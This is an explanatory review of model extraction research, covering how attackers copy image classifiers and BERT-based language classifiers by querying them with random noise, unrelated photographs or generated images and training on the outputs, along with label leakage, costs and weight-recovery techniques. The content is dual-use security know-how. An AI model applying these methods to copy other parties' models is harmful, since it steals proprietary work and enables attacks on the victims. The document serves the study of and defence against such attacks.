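An attacker can copy a classifier by sending it inputs, recording its outputs and training a new model on them. The inputs don't have to resemble the classifier's training data. In 2019 and 2020, researchers copied image classifiers using random pixels, unrelated photographs, and images produced by a generator during the attack. The copies ranged from almost as accurate as the originals to no better than guessing. Newer work mostly uses these attacks as baselines, but they still provide much of the evidence about what attackers can learn from a classifier's outputs on inputs far from its training data.

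### Extraction as distillation

Extraction takes its method from knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The engineers usually own the teacher and have its training data. An attacker has neither, so they must find other inputs and train the student on the teacher's outputs for those.

For each query x, the attacker records the victim's soft label, p(k | x). They then train a copy, whose own probabilities are q(k | x), to minimise

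average over queries x of −(sum over k of p(k | x) × ln q(k | x))

This loss is cross-entropy with the victim's probabilities in place of the correct label. It is lowest when the copy gives the same probabilities as the victim, whether or not the victim is right. If an animal classifier calls a house number a dog with 0.909 confidence, the attacker can train the copy on that answer just as they would on an answer about a real dog.

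The attacker ends up with a model that behaves like the victim but need not have the same weights. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) treats copying behavior and recovering weights as separate goals, listing most attacks on deep networks under "functionality" and equation-solving attacks on simple models under "parameters". A working copy is enough to start a cheaper rival service, and the attacker can also experiment on it in private. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues were the first to build a copy, find small changes to inputs that fooled it, and use the same changes against the victim.

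### What two answers can reveal

A very small model shows how an answer to an unfamiliar input can carry information. Suppose a two-class logistic model takes a single number x and was trained on values between 0 and 1. Its weight is 2 and its bias is −1, so its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the first class's probability to the second's, are 2x − 1. An attacker knows that the model has this form but not its weight w or bias β. They send x = 3 and x = −2, both well outside the training range.

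The first class gets a probability of about 0.9933 at x = 3 and 0.0067 at x = −2. With exact values, the log-odds are 5 and −5, so

3w + β = 5
−2w + β = −5

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 5w = 10, so w = 2 and β = −1. The attacker knows that the boundary between the classes is at x = 0.5, in the middle of the training data, although neither query was near it.

Now suppose the service rounds to two decimal places and the attacker sends x = 10. The log-odds are 19, and the service returns 1.00. Any model with 10w + β of at least about 5.3 would return the same number, so the attacker learns almost nothing about the two parameters. For example, a model with weight 1 and bias −4 would also return 1.00, and its boundary is at x = 4.

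If the service instead returned 0.5 for every input outside the training range, x = 3 and x = −2 would both get 0.5 whatever the parameters were. The attacker might work out where the training range ends, but not where the boundary between the two classes is.

Hard labels at 3 and −2 show only that the boundary lies between those points. An attacker can narrow that interval with more queries, but those queries have to use inputs from the training range. No number of labels reveals w, which sets how quickly confidence changes with x.

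The leak therefore comes from answers that vary with the input, not from high confidence. The two answers that exposed the model had a confidence of 0.993, while the answer with a confidence of 1.00 revealed far less.

Two answers are enough here because the same two parameters determine the model's output for every input. In a deep ReLU network, solving for the function in one distant region does not locate the boundaries among real photographs. But all the regions share the same weights, so a copy trained to match the victim in one region may also match it in others, though this has to be tested experimentally.

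### Random noise and random words

Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, tried the least informative queries they could. They generated 600,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, with each pixel randomly black or white. The share of pixels that were on ranged from about 1% to 91% across the images. They sent the images to a small convolutional network, recorded its soft labels and used them to train a copy with the same architecture. They did this for victim networks trained on four ten-class datasets.

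| Victim's training data | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Noise images assigned to the rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.0% | 95.9% | 198 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 94.8% | 81.2% | 272 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.2% | 75.3% | 12 |
| notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) | 88.6% | 10.5% | 3,950 |

The digit copy classified 96% of digits correctly, even though it was trained without any images of digits. The letter copy was about as accurate as guessing and gave nearly every image the same label.

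The last column shows that the letter classifier spread its labels over the noise more evenly than any of the others, so a lack of variety in its answers does not explain that failure. The answers apparently varied in ways that had little to do with telling real letters apart. Within a dataset, though, rare labels do seem to cause errors in the copy. The clothing classifier labeled only 12 of the 600,000 noise images as sneakers, and its copy mistook many sneakers for sandals.

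The kind of noise mattered more than the amount. A smaller test on MNIST used less training and about a tenth of the main experiment's 600,000 queries. Noise in which each pixel was a random shade of grey produced a copy with 11.7% accuracy, while random black and white pixels gave 76.6%. The best result was 98.0%, higher than in the main experiment. It came from images generated with the Ising model, a model of magnetism in which neighbouring points tend to have the same value, so the images contain blotches instead of isolated dots. Roberts and colleagues think these images worked best because their nearby pixels are correlated, as in real images.

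This attacker had large advantages, including knowledge of the architecture, full soft labels and unlimited queries. Roberts and colleagues say they were not trying to show a realistic attack. Despite the paper's title, they measured the copies' accuracy, not whether their weights matched the victim's.

Noise can also work on colour images if the task is easy enough. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied a house-number classifier using completely random inputs. The copy reached over 84% accuracy, compared with the victim's 96.2%. They suggest that recognising digits is simple enough for a network to learn the necessary features even from noise.

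Attackers can also copy language classifiers by querying them with meaningless strings of random words. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna and colleagues (2019) did this to models built on BERT, a pretrained language network. For tasks whose inputs need a particular structure, such as a passage and a question about it, they added simple rules for assembling the strings. Their copies also started from a pretrained language network. Random text is probably closer to such a network's training data than random pixels are to an image classifier's, because it is made of real words whose meanings the network has already learned.

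### Unrelated photographs

The standard attack on larger image classifiers in this period used real photographs of other things. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) sent each victim 60,000 images drawn at random from ImageNet and trained a copy on the victim's soft labels. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet images and added two victims of their own. The second column below gives the share of the victim's class names that also appear in ImageNet.

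| Victim's task | Shared classes | Original victim | Original copy | Replication victim | Replication copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | – | – |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| 43 traffic signs | 0% | – | – | 98.1% | 94.8% |
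| CIFAR-10 | 0% | – | – | 94.6% | 88.2% |

In the replication, the copies' accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 94.8%, which is 0.75 to 0.97 times the accuracy of the victim models. The eye-disease copy was the weakest in both studies.

Many of the labels the attacker collected made no sense, because a bird classifier must assign a bird species to every photograph, whatever it shows. More than 90% of its species never appeared among the queries, but Orekondy and colleagues found that the copies could still recognise real members of classes missing from them. The closed-world assumption helped the attacker, since a victim that rejected unfamiliar photographs would have supplied no labels for them.

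Shared classes probably help, but they can't be the whole explanation. The object classifier has the largest overlap and one of the best copies, yet the traffic-sign copy did just as well with no overlap. The count of shared classes also understates the similarity for CIFAR-10, because ImageNet has many dog breeds but no class called "dog".

Pretraining also matters. Every victim in the table, and every copy, began as a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. The queries differed from the data for the victim's final task but resembled the images it was pretrained on. Atli and colleagues also attacked two smaller victims trained from scratch. The traffic-sign copy reached only 54.5% against the victim's 91.5%, and the CIFAR-10 copy 61.4% against 84.5%. These victims also had a different architecture and training procedure, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining. A mismatch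 in architecture alone reduced accuracy less. When the victim was a pretrained ResNet-34 and the copy started from a pretrained VGG-16, the traffic-sign copy reached 90.1%.

A copy that starts from a good pretrained network has already learned a great deal about images before the first query, so the accuracies in the table do not show how much of the copy's accuracy came from the victim's answers. Measuring that requires a controlled comparison.

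The choice of photographs makes a large difference. When Atli and colleagues queried the other four victims with images of retinas instead of ImageNet, the copies reached between 3.9% and 41.9% accuracy. Retinas look much alike, so the victims' answers probably varied little. Even a varied collection can cover some classes poorly. The CIFAR-10 victim labelled few ImageNet photographs "deer" or "horse". The copy recognised 79% of horses, compared with the victim's 96%, but was only two percentage points behind on cars.

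Truong and colleagues tested the effect of distance more directly by using three sets of images to copy one CIFAR-10 victim with 95.5% accuracy.

| Queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 93.5% |
| House numbers | 66.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 37.2% |

They also blended CIFAR-10 images with house numbers or digits, pixel by pixel, and the copy got worse as the share of the foreign image grew. They conclude that the queries must be close to the training data when the task is complex, whereas Orekondy and colleagues had concluded that any large, diverse collection would work. The two findings are reasonably compatible, because a collection as varied as ImageNet, unlike a collection of digits, will contain images close to those in most photographic tasks.

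### When the victim is confident about everything

Orekondy and colleagues also tried a method that chose queries during the attack. The attacker's images had their own labels, such as "finch" or "ladder", and the method learned to favour the labels whose images earned the highest reward. One reward was the gap between the victim's two largest probabilities. They reasoned that a victim is most confident on images like those it was trained on, so favouring confident predictions should help the attacker find such images.

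This worked well when the pool of 2.2 million images included the victim's own training data. The copy of the bird classifier needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random selection reached with 60,000. The gains were mostly small when the pool contained only unrelated photographs.

The method did not help against the eye-disease classifier, where the copy reached 48.3% with chosen queries and 48.9% with random ones, even when the pool included the training data. Orekondy and colleagues explain that this victim was confident about every image, so its confidence was useless for choosing queries. Its overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore hindered the attacker, who could still train a copy on the soft labels but could not use them to find the images that most resembled the training data.

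Some services restrict which inputs an attacker can use. Orekondy and colleagues copied a commercial service that describes faces, reaching 76% to 82% of its accuracy for about $30 in queries. The service returned probabilities only when it found a face in the picture, so they had to query it with photographs of faces.

### Queries made by a generator

An attacker with no suitable photographs can let the attack produce its own queries. Truong and colleagues train two networks at once. A generator turns lists of random numbers into images, and a copy learns to match the victim's answers to them. If v(k) and s(k) are the raw scores that the victim and the copy give to class k, their disagreement on an image x is

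L(x) = sum over k of |v(k) − s(k)|

In each round, the attacker first updates the generator to increase L and then updates the copy several times to reduce it. The generator keeps producing images on which the copy gets the victim's scores wrong, and these images change as the copy improves. They don't have to resemble anything recognizable, and the attacker uses no real photographs to train either network.

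The service returns probabilities, but the formula uses raw scores. For any one input, the logarithm of each class's probability equals its raw score minus a constant shared by all classes. Truong and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting the average of the logarithms. In the three-class example from the first section, the cat's probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 have the logarithms −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. Subtracting their average, −1.84, gives 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. The true scores were 4, 2 and 1, so the differences between the recovered scores are right, but each score is 2.33 too low. The method recovers the exact scores when the victim's scores average zero, and the averages were almost exactly zero in the three networks they checked. Without this step, the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.2%.

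Updating the generator is harder, because the attacker can't compute gradients through a victim whose weights are hidden. The attack estimates them instead. It shifts the image by a tiny step ε in a random direction u, queries the victim again and computes

slope = (L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε

If the slope is positive, the generator should move its images in that direction, and otherwise in the opposite one. A single direction per image gives a very poor estimate of the gradient, but it was enough, and it left about 71% of the queries for training the copy. But the sign has to be right. When the researchers reversed the estimated direction at random half the time, the copy never got past 20% accuracy.

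The attack copied a house-number classifier with 2 million queries. The copy was 95.2% accurate, compared with 96.2% for the victim. On CIFAR-10, where the victim's accuracy was 95.5%, the copy reached 88.1% with 20 million queries and 89.9% with 30 million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 20 million queries is 400 per training image. These totals exclude any queries spent on finding good settings, and Truong and colleagues warn that the results can be sensitive to the settings.

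The attack used a step ε of 0.001, which will often change the victim's probabilities by less than 0.01. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places should therefore disrupt this attack, as it would the SPOOF search, but later versions of the attack have worked with only hard labels.

### Soft labels and hard labels

Attackers do better with soft labels, though the size of the advantage varies greatly. When Orekondy and colleagues copied the 256-class object classifier, a copy trained on only the top label reached 0.76 to 0.84 times the accuracy of one trained on full soft labels. The ratio was 0.91 with the top two probabilities, 0.96 with the top five, and 0.99 with the probabilities rounded to two decimal places.

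Atli and colleagues repeated the comparison on all five of their victims.

| Victim | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Copy, soft labels | Copy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Atli and colleagues attribute the loss to the number of classes, since a single label leaves out more when there are more probabilities. The results for objects and birds fit this explanation, but the result for traffic signs does not, because that copy lost less than one percentage point with 43 classes, while the CIFAR-10 copy lost more than 17 with ten. They also describe the CIFAR-10 loss as low or zero, which their own figures contradict. Most of the soft-label copies in this table did worse than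 those in the main replication, where the CIFAR-10 copy reached 88.2%, so the two sets of results are best treated separately.

Later results are consistent with this. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, collected results from dozens of attacks and found that attacks did better with soft labels in every paper that tried both kinds of output. Among attacks that generate their own queries against CIFAR-10 classifiers, one reached 91.2% accuracy with soft labels and 84.5% with hard labels, using 8 million queries in each case. Another reached 91.3% and 78.7% with 20 million. When attackers used 10,000 queries of unrelated photographs, switching from soft to hard labels reduced one attack's fidelity from 77.3% to 64.2%, but another's only from 77.8% to 75.4%. Hiding the probabilities usually makes the copy worse, but it doesn't reliably stop the attack.

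### What makes a copy good

*Attackers Can Do Better* also reports one of the few systematic tests of what determines success. Using only hard labels, the researchers trained 180 copies of each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, varying the copy's architecture and the source and number of queries. The queries came from CIFAR-10 itself, from CINIC-10 (which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes), or from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The next table gives the accuracy of copies of a victim that scored 93.6%.

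| Number of queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

Queries that were more similar to the victim's training data gave better copies at every query budget. The best copy was more accurate than the victim, probably because it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and the victim did not.

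Using active learning to choose the images the copy was likely to learn most from raised the result for 10,000 generated images to 78.5%, about what one earlier attack achieved with 20 million generated queries and hard labels. Oliynyk and colleagues call their version data-free, like the earlier attacks, but their generated images were meant to show the victim's ten classes, so the attacker had to know what those were. Stable Diffusion had also learned from a vast number of real photographs. The result is strong evidence that an attacker can copy a classifier with few queries, but we can learn little from it about queries that belong to none of the classes.

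An attacker whose queries are easy to classify can also overestimate the copy's accuracy. The copy trained on 45,000 generated images classified 95.1% of held-out generated images correctly, but only 77.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images. An attacker using CINIC-10, which is harder than CIFAR-10, would underestimate the copy, which scored 71.0% on held-out CINIC-10 images and 89.4% on the CIFAR-10 test images. Without real examples to test on, an attacker may not know whether the copy works.

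The study also found an exception to the earlier finding that victims trained from scratch are harder to copy. When Oliynyk and colleagues trained a small copy from scratch on 45,000 generated images, it matched 68% of the answers from a victim trained from scratch but only 51% of those from a pretrained victim. A copy seems to do best when its training history resembles the victim's, so training a victim from scratch does not reliably protect it from copying.

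Copies reproduce a victim's correct answers far more often than its mistakes. Even with the victim's architecture and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images as queries, copies matched 95% to 98% of the victims' correct answers on test images but only 21% to 51% of the wrong ones. Accurate classifiers are therefore the easiest to copy faithfully. On unfamiliar inputs, every answer is a mistake because no class is correct. These studies tested copies on images from the victim's own task, so they do not show whether a copy would repeat the victim's answers on such inputs, such as by labeling the same images of house numbers as dogs.

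Results from different papers remain difficult to compare. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 attacks on image classifiers and found that only a small fraction had set-ups similar enough to compare, since attackers differed in their data, their access and their knowledge of the victim. Papers can also run the same attack with different kinds of data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two standard attacks but sets aside a fifth of each victim's own dataset for the attacker's use. Its copies therefore learn from in-distribution queries, and their success is not evidence that unrelated queries would work.

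### Medical classifiers

Medical images are a harder test because experts have to label them and hospitals rarely publish them. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker only 5,000 queries and hard labels. The main victim was RadFormer, a network that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images with 90.2% accuracy. The attacker took the queries from a public set of gallbladder ultrasound videos and ignored its diagnoses.

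These inputs are only mildly unfamiliar to the classifier, since they show the same organ through the same kind of instrument. Raj and colleagues consider ordinary photographs unsuitable for the task because they look so different. The eye-disease results suggest that such photographs have some use against a medical classifier, but those attacks used many more queries and produced poor copies.

With randomly chosen queries, the copies reached between 62.3% and 71.3%, depending on their architecture. Raj and colleagues suspect that a hard label on an unfamiliar image often carries little information, and they designed a method called QueryWise to get more information from each label. It first trains a copy on the 5,000 answers. That copy then gives soft labels to the queried images and to thousands of video frames that the attacker never sent. A second copy trains on these soft labels, using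 an unsent frame only if the first copy's confidence in it is above 0.95.

The best copy reached 77.0% accuracy, up from 71.3% for the same architecture without QueryWise. Raj and colleagues stress that this is higher than the accuracy of two radiologists on the task, 70.0% and 68.3%. The copy caught 90% of the cancers, compared with the radiologists' 71% and 73%, but it correctly cleared only 76% of the patients without cancer, compared with their 87% and 81%. It also agreed with RadFormer on only 77% of the test images.

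## How much the answers to unfamiliar inputs are worth to a copier

A copy can be accurate even if the victim's answers contributed very little to it, because the attacker may also have real training images, a pretrained network or an image generator. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate these influences and concludes that success depends mostly on how much in-distribution data the attacker already has, and that answers to unfamiliar inputs mainly help attackers who have very little of it.

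### One line or several

The argument starts with a classifier that sorts points in a plane using the boundary y = αx. The familiar region runs from x = 20 to x = 80, and points with x from 0 to 20 or from 80 to 100 are out-of-distribution. The attacker wants to reproduce the boundary in the familiar region but doesn't know where that region begins or ends.

If the same line runs through the whole plane, α is the only unknown. Shafran and colleagues say an attacker needs two data points to find it, and these can lie anywhere. If α = 1, for example, an attacker who finds the boundary at (90, 90) also knows that it passes through (50, 50).

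Now suppose each unfamiliar stretch has its own line, with a separate slope and intercept. The attacker has to fit 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 parameters, which takes at least six points. With two extra lines in each stretch, there are 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 parameters, which take at least ten points. The boundary in the familiar region is the same as before, but a point at x = 90 no longer gives any information about it.

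These counts make the attacker's task look somewhat easier than it is. They treat every query as a point on the boundary, although a hard label only shows which side of it the query is on. They also leave out the unknown places where one line ends and the next begins. Even so, answers to distant inputs help only if the parameters that produce them also shape the boundary in the familiar region.

### What the extra queries added

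Shafran and colleagues attacked two main victim models. One was the CIFAR-10 classifier that Truong and colleagues had copied, which was 95.5% accurate. The other, which was 83.6% accurate, was a BERT language model fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to classify whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

Each attacker held a random share of the victim's own training data and received full soft labels. The attacker could send as many queries as there were examples in the full training set, and could use other inputs for the queries left over after its share. For CIFAR-10 these were random pixels, house numbers or CIFAR-100 photographs. For MNLI they were random letters, real words in a meaningless order, or sentences from Wikipedia. In a separate test, the attacker could send 20 million queries produced by Truong and colleagues' generator.

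With no extra queries, an attacker holding 10% of the training data got a copy with 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.9% on MNLI. With half the training data, the copy's accuracy was 92.1% and 81.9%.

On CIFAR-10, extra queries improved the attacker with 1% of the data (500 images) by up to 50%, and the attacker with half the data by at most 1.4%. The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points. They are probably percentage points, because elsewhere the paper describes a rise from 26.43% to 47.24% as 20.8%. The distinction hardly matters for the smaller gain, since the copy ends up at about 93.5% either way.

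Comparing the gains of 50 and 1.4 points overstates how quickly extra queries lose their value. The attacker with half the data started only 3.4 points behind the victim, so gaining 1.4 points closed about two-fifths of the gap. Because the budget was fixed, that attacker also had only 25,000 extra queries, compared with 49,500 for the attacker with 1% of the data.

The kind of query greatly affected the copy's accuracy. For the attacker with 500 training images, querying the victim with random pixels produced a copy with 47.2% accuracy, while querying it with house numbers produced one with 75.3%. Truong and colleagues' copy of the same victim had reached 93.5% using only CIFAR-100 photographs, slightly more than the 92.1% reached here with half the real training set. The two experiments may have used different numbers of queries, but the comparison suggests that answers about photographs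 of other objects can be roughly as useful to a copier as 25,000 genuine training images.

Shafran and colleagues argue that unfamiliar queries can replace familiar ones only when they reveal something about the boundaries in the familiar region, for example because the two kinds of data are similar enough. They suspect this is why ImageNet photographs were a great help in copying classifiers of indoor scenes and objects when attackers had little data of their own. Task difficulty also matters. For a classifier of house numbers, 5% of the training data was enough to make a good copy without any other queries.

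### A victim with unrelated answers

Shafran and colleagues built a modified victim to test whether the gains came from the victim's answers to unfamiliar inputs. The modified victim answers normally when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise gives a false answer.

To produce a false answer for a CIFAR-10 query, the program uses a separate pretrained network to turn the query into features, then finds the nearest of 50 stored reference points, five for each class. Each reference point is mapped to a class other than its own, and the program draws a set of scores typical of that other class. Similar queries therefore tend to get the same wrong class with a realistic soft label, so an attacker sees plausible boundaries that are unrelated to the real ones.

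This time the attacker could send as many extra queries as there are examples in a full training set, on top of its own data. Against the modified victim, the gain from these queries shrank or disappeared, and some copies were worse than copies made without them. Attackers with the least training data lost the most. The copies had learned some of the false boundaries. When the extra queries were images of house numbers, the CIFAR-10 copy reproduced the false answers more often than the 10% expected from guessing.

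The gain disappeared when unrelated answers replaced the real ones, so an ordinary closed-world classifier must give a copier useful information when it labels unfamiliar inputs.

The effect on MNLI was weaker for shuffled words and Wikipedia sentences. The victim was overconfident about many of these queries, which helped the attacker because those queries cleared the threshold and got genuine answers.

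The image classifier had the same problem. At its normal settings, it gave more than 90% confidence to 59% of random images, so a threshold of 0.90 would have let most of them through. Shafran and colleagues therefore applied a softmax temperature of 2, which reduced the share to 0.00001%. They present this second figure as the chance of hitting the in-distribution region by accident, but it reflects the classifier's confidence and shows very little about how rare familiar inputs are. Random pixels practically never form a photograph, whatever the temperature, yet changing the temperature alone reduced the estimate by a factor of nearly six million.

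The higher temperature also led the modified victim to give false answers on many familiar images.

| Confidence threshold | Familiar CIFAR-10 images given false answers | Modified victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 0.90 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.95 | 40.5% | 60.4% |
| 0.99 | 99.7% | 2.3% |

A confidence threshold of 0.90 at temperature 2 is much stricter than the same threshold at the normal temperature of 1. If the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, it corresponds to a threshold of 0.9986 at temperature 1.

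The results at high thresholds are weaker evidence because some of the attacker's genuine CIFAR-10 images also fell below the threshold and got false answers. Part of the damage to the copies may therefore have come from wrong labels on familiar images. A better detector would separate the two effects more cleanly, and Shafran and colleagues expect that it would also make the unfamiliar queries less useful. They use the modified victim to measure the value of those queries and do not propose it as a defence.

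They also argue on theoretical grounds that attackers can't easily avoid the false answers, building on a proof that robustly detecting adversarially altered inputs is about as hard as robustly classifying them. On this view, an attacker who had labels and could reliably recognise in-distribution inputs could already classify them and wouldn't need the victim. But an attacker doesn't need a robust detector. Someone who knows that the classes are cats, ships and lorries can send pictures of them, and most of the answers will probably be genuine.

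### The victim as a source of labels

Shafran and colleagues also trained copies on the same real training examples using the victim's soft labels, its hard labels, or the true labels from the dataset. The three kinds of copy were almost equally accurate. They also learned at about the same speed when trained on 30% of the data.

They conclude that for an attacker who already has suitable images, the victim model is essentially a source of labels, which a paid annotator could also supply. The model's confidence scores for each image added little.

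The results differ when the attacker knows little and the queries are far from the training data. The next table shows the accuracy of copied CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Share of training data held | Extra queries | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random pixels | 26.4% | 47.2% |
| 1% | House numbers | 68.1% | 75.3% |
| 10% | Random pixels | 81.3% | 82.6% |

Random pixels have no correct label, so an annotator could not replace the victim here. The oracle argument therefore holds only for familiar images. The victim's answers to unfamiliar images give the attacker information about the victim itself, and the probabilities contain more of it than the label does.

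Even on familiar images, the victim's labels may be hard to buy elsewhere. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) considers a victim model trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker uses it to label ImageNet photographs, hoping to train a better classifier than ImageNet's own labels would produce. Shafran and colleagues accept that medical labels can also be hard to buy.

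Their experiments measure success only by accuracy, but an attacker may want a copy mainly to find small changes to inputs that also fool the victim. Researchers call the share of such changes that work on both models transferability. It is hard to compare across papers because the maximum size of the changes varies, from 0.01 to 0.90 in the 12 papers Oliynyk and colleagues found that report it. In the experiments for *Attackers Can Do Better*, which used extremely small changes, Oliynyk and colleagues measured transferability of only 0% to 16%, although many of the copies were accurate.

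### The price of 20 million queries

An attack saves money only if it costs less than building the model honestly. Shafran and colleagues express this as

n × (p + c) > n(a) × (p(a) + c(a))

The left side is the owner's cost for n examples, each with a labelling price p and a collection cost c. The right side is the same sum for the attacker, who pays p(a) per query.

Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images at Amazon's price of $0.04 each would cost $2,400. Truong and colleagues' attack used 20 million generated queries, which cost nothing to collect. It breaks even at

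$2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012 per query

Any higher price makes it cheaper to pay for the labels. An attacker who sends only 3,000 real training images breaks even at $0.80 per query. (The paper names Google as the labelling service in this calculation but uses Amazon's total. Google's price came to $2,000, which would lower the first figure to $0.0001.)

The calculation is a good argument against that attack, but not against unfamiliar queries in general. Atli and colleagues had used 100,000 ImageNet photographs to get a CIFAR-10 copy with 88.2% accuracy, practically the same as the 88.1% from 20 million generated queries. Their attack would break even at a price of $0.024, which is 200 times higher. It had the advantage of starting the copy from a model pretrained on ImageNet, which anyone can download.

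The $0.80 figure is also less impressive because the two attacks don't produce equally accurate copies. A copy trained on 10% of the CIFAR-10 data reached 79.2% accuracy, so one trained on 5% would presumably fall well short of the generator attack's 88.1%.

The largest omission is the cost of collecting data. Shafran and colleagues set it to zero because anyone can gather pictures of cats and lorries from the web. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10, but it removes the expense that unfamiliar queries are supposed to save. With gallbladder ultrasound scans, both the images and the labels would be expensive, so an attacker could pay much more per query and still save money. The calculation also leaves out computing costs, which matter more for large models than for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

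### Attackers who bring an image generator

Shafran and colleagues argue that an attacker can reduce the amount of data or the number of queries needed, but not both, unless the unfamiliar queries happen to be informative about the real task. Newer attacks seem to reduce both.

In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion for pictures of each class by name. They trained a copy on these pictures before querying the victim, then sent the victim some of the pictures and continued training the copy on the victim's hard labels.

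| Task | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.6% | about 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 81.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 200,000 | 87.9% | about 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 45.5% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 60.5% | 79.9% |

In the first row, a copy that had never received an answer from the victim was already 80.6% accurate, and 5,000 answers added only about one percentage point. Shi and colleagues stress that earlier attacks reached just 10% to 13% with the same number of queries, but those attacks had to train their own generators from scratch, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of using Stable Diffusion. On CIFAR-100, the victim's answers added about 15 points.

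Pretraining the copy has a similar effect. With 1,000 real CIFAR-10 images and only hard labels, Oliynyk and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-18 copy reached 82.3%, while a small copy trained from scratch reached 50.4%. The two copies have different architectures, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Still, Shafran and colleagues' attacker needed 5,000 images and full soft labels to reach 79.2%.

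The copy must have learned most of its features from a source other than the answers to its queries. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits. For ten classes that is 3.3 bits, so 10,000 hard labels carry at most about 33,000 bits. The ResNet-34 that Oliynyk and colleagues copied with that many queries has about 21 million weights. The answers can show which of a copy's existing features go with which class, but they can't convey the features themselves.

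So the recent attacks support the claim that the attacker's prior knowledge matters most, but they undermine the conclusion that the threat is exaggerated. Prior knowledge used to mean a share of the victim's training data, which is hard to get. It now includes pretrained networks and image generators that are free or cheap. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that any description of what an attacker knows should include pretrained models, and complain that many researchers don't report whether they used one.

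It is less clear how far this extends beyond everyday objects. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 38 attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers, and an image generator can easily draw all ten classes. It may be much worse at drawing gallbladder tumours or faults in a factory part, and an attacker may not know the class names.

An attacker can also use a generator to search for informative queries. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) used Stable Diffusion to look for images on which the victim's probabilities were spread as evenly as possible, since these should lie near its decision boundaries. With 2,000 queries, the copy of a house-number classifier agreed with the victim on 52.1% of inputs, which the paper reports as over 16% better than attacks that train a generator from scratch.

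They attribute the advantage to older attacks wasting their first queries on noise, for which they say the victim's boundaries are undefined. That is too strong, because a closed-world classifier has boundaries everywhere. Noise is inefficient but can still work, as Truong and colleagues had shown by copying a house-number classifier to over 84% accuracy with only random pixels. The description of the experiment also leaves it unclear what guided the search, since the victim supposedly returned only its top label, and a single label contains no spread of probabilities to maximise.

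### Recovering the weights themselves

Some attacks solve for the victim's weights instead of training a copy on examples, so their queries need not resemble real data. Shafran and colleagues leave these attacks aside because they take far more queries than ordinary copying. But they are the strongest evidence that answers to arbitrary inputs can reveal how a network behaves on familiar ones.

The method relies on the flat pieces that make up a ReLU network. Wherever a hidden unit switches on or off, two pieces meet in a crease. If x is a point on the crease and d is a direction, the attacker computes

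D(d) = (f(x + εd) + f(x − εd) − 2f(x)) / ε

for a tiny step ε. On a flat piece, the two changes cancel and D is zero. On a crease, they don't.

For example, a unit might compute ReLU(3x₁ − 4x₂ + b), and the rest of the network might multiply its output by 2. At the unit's crease, a step along x₁ gives D = 6, a step along x₂ gives D = 8, and a step along both gives D = 2 × |3 − 4| = 2. If the weights had the same sign, the last result would be 6 + 8 = 14, so they must have opposite signs. The attacker now knows that the weights are in the ratio 3 to −4, but not which one is negative. The scale doesn't matter, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged.

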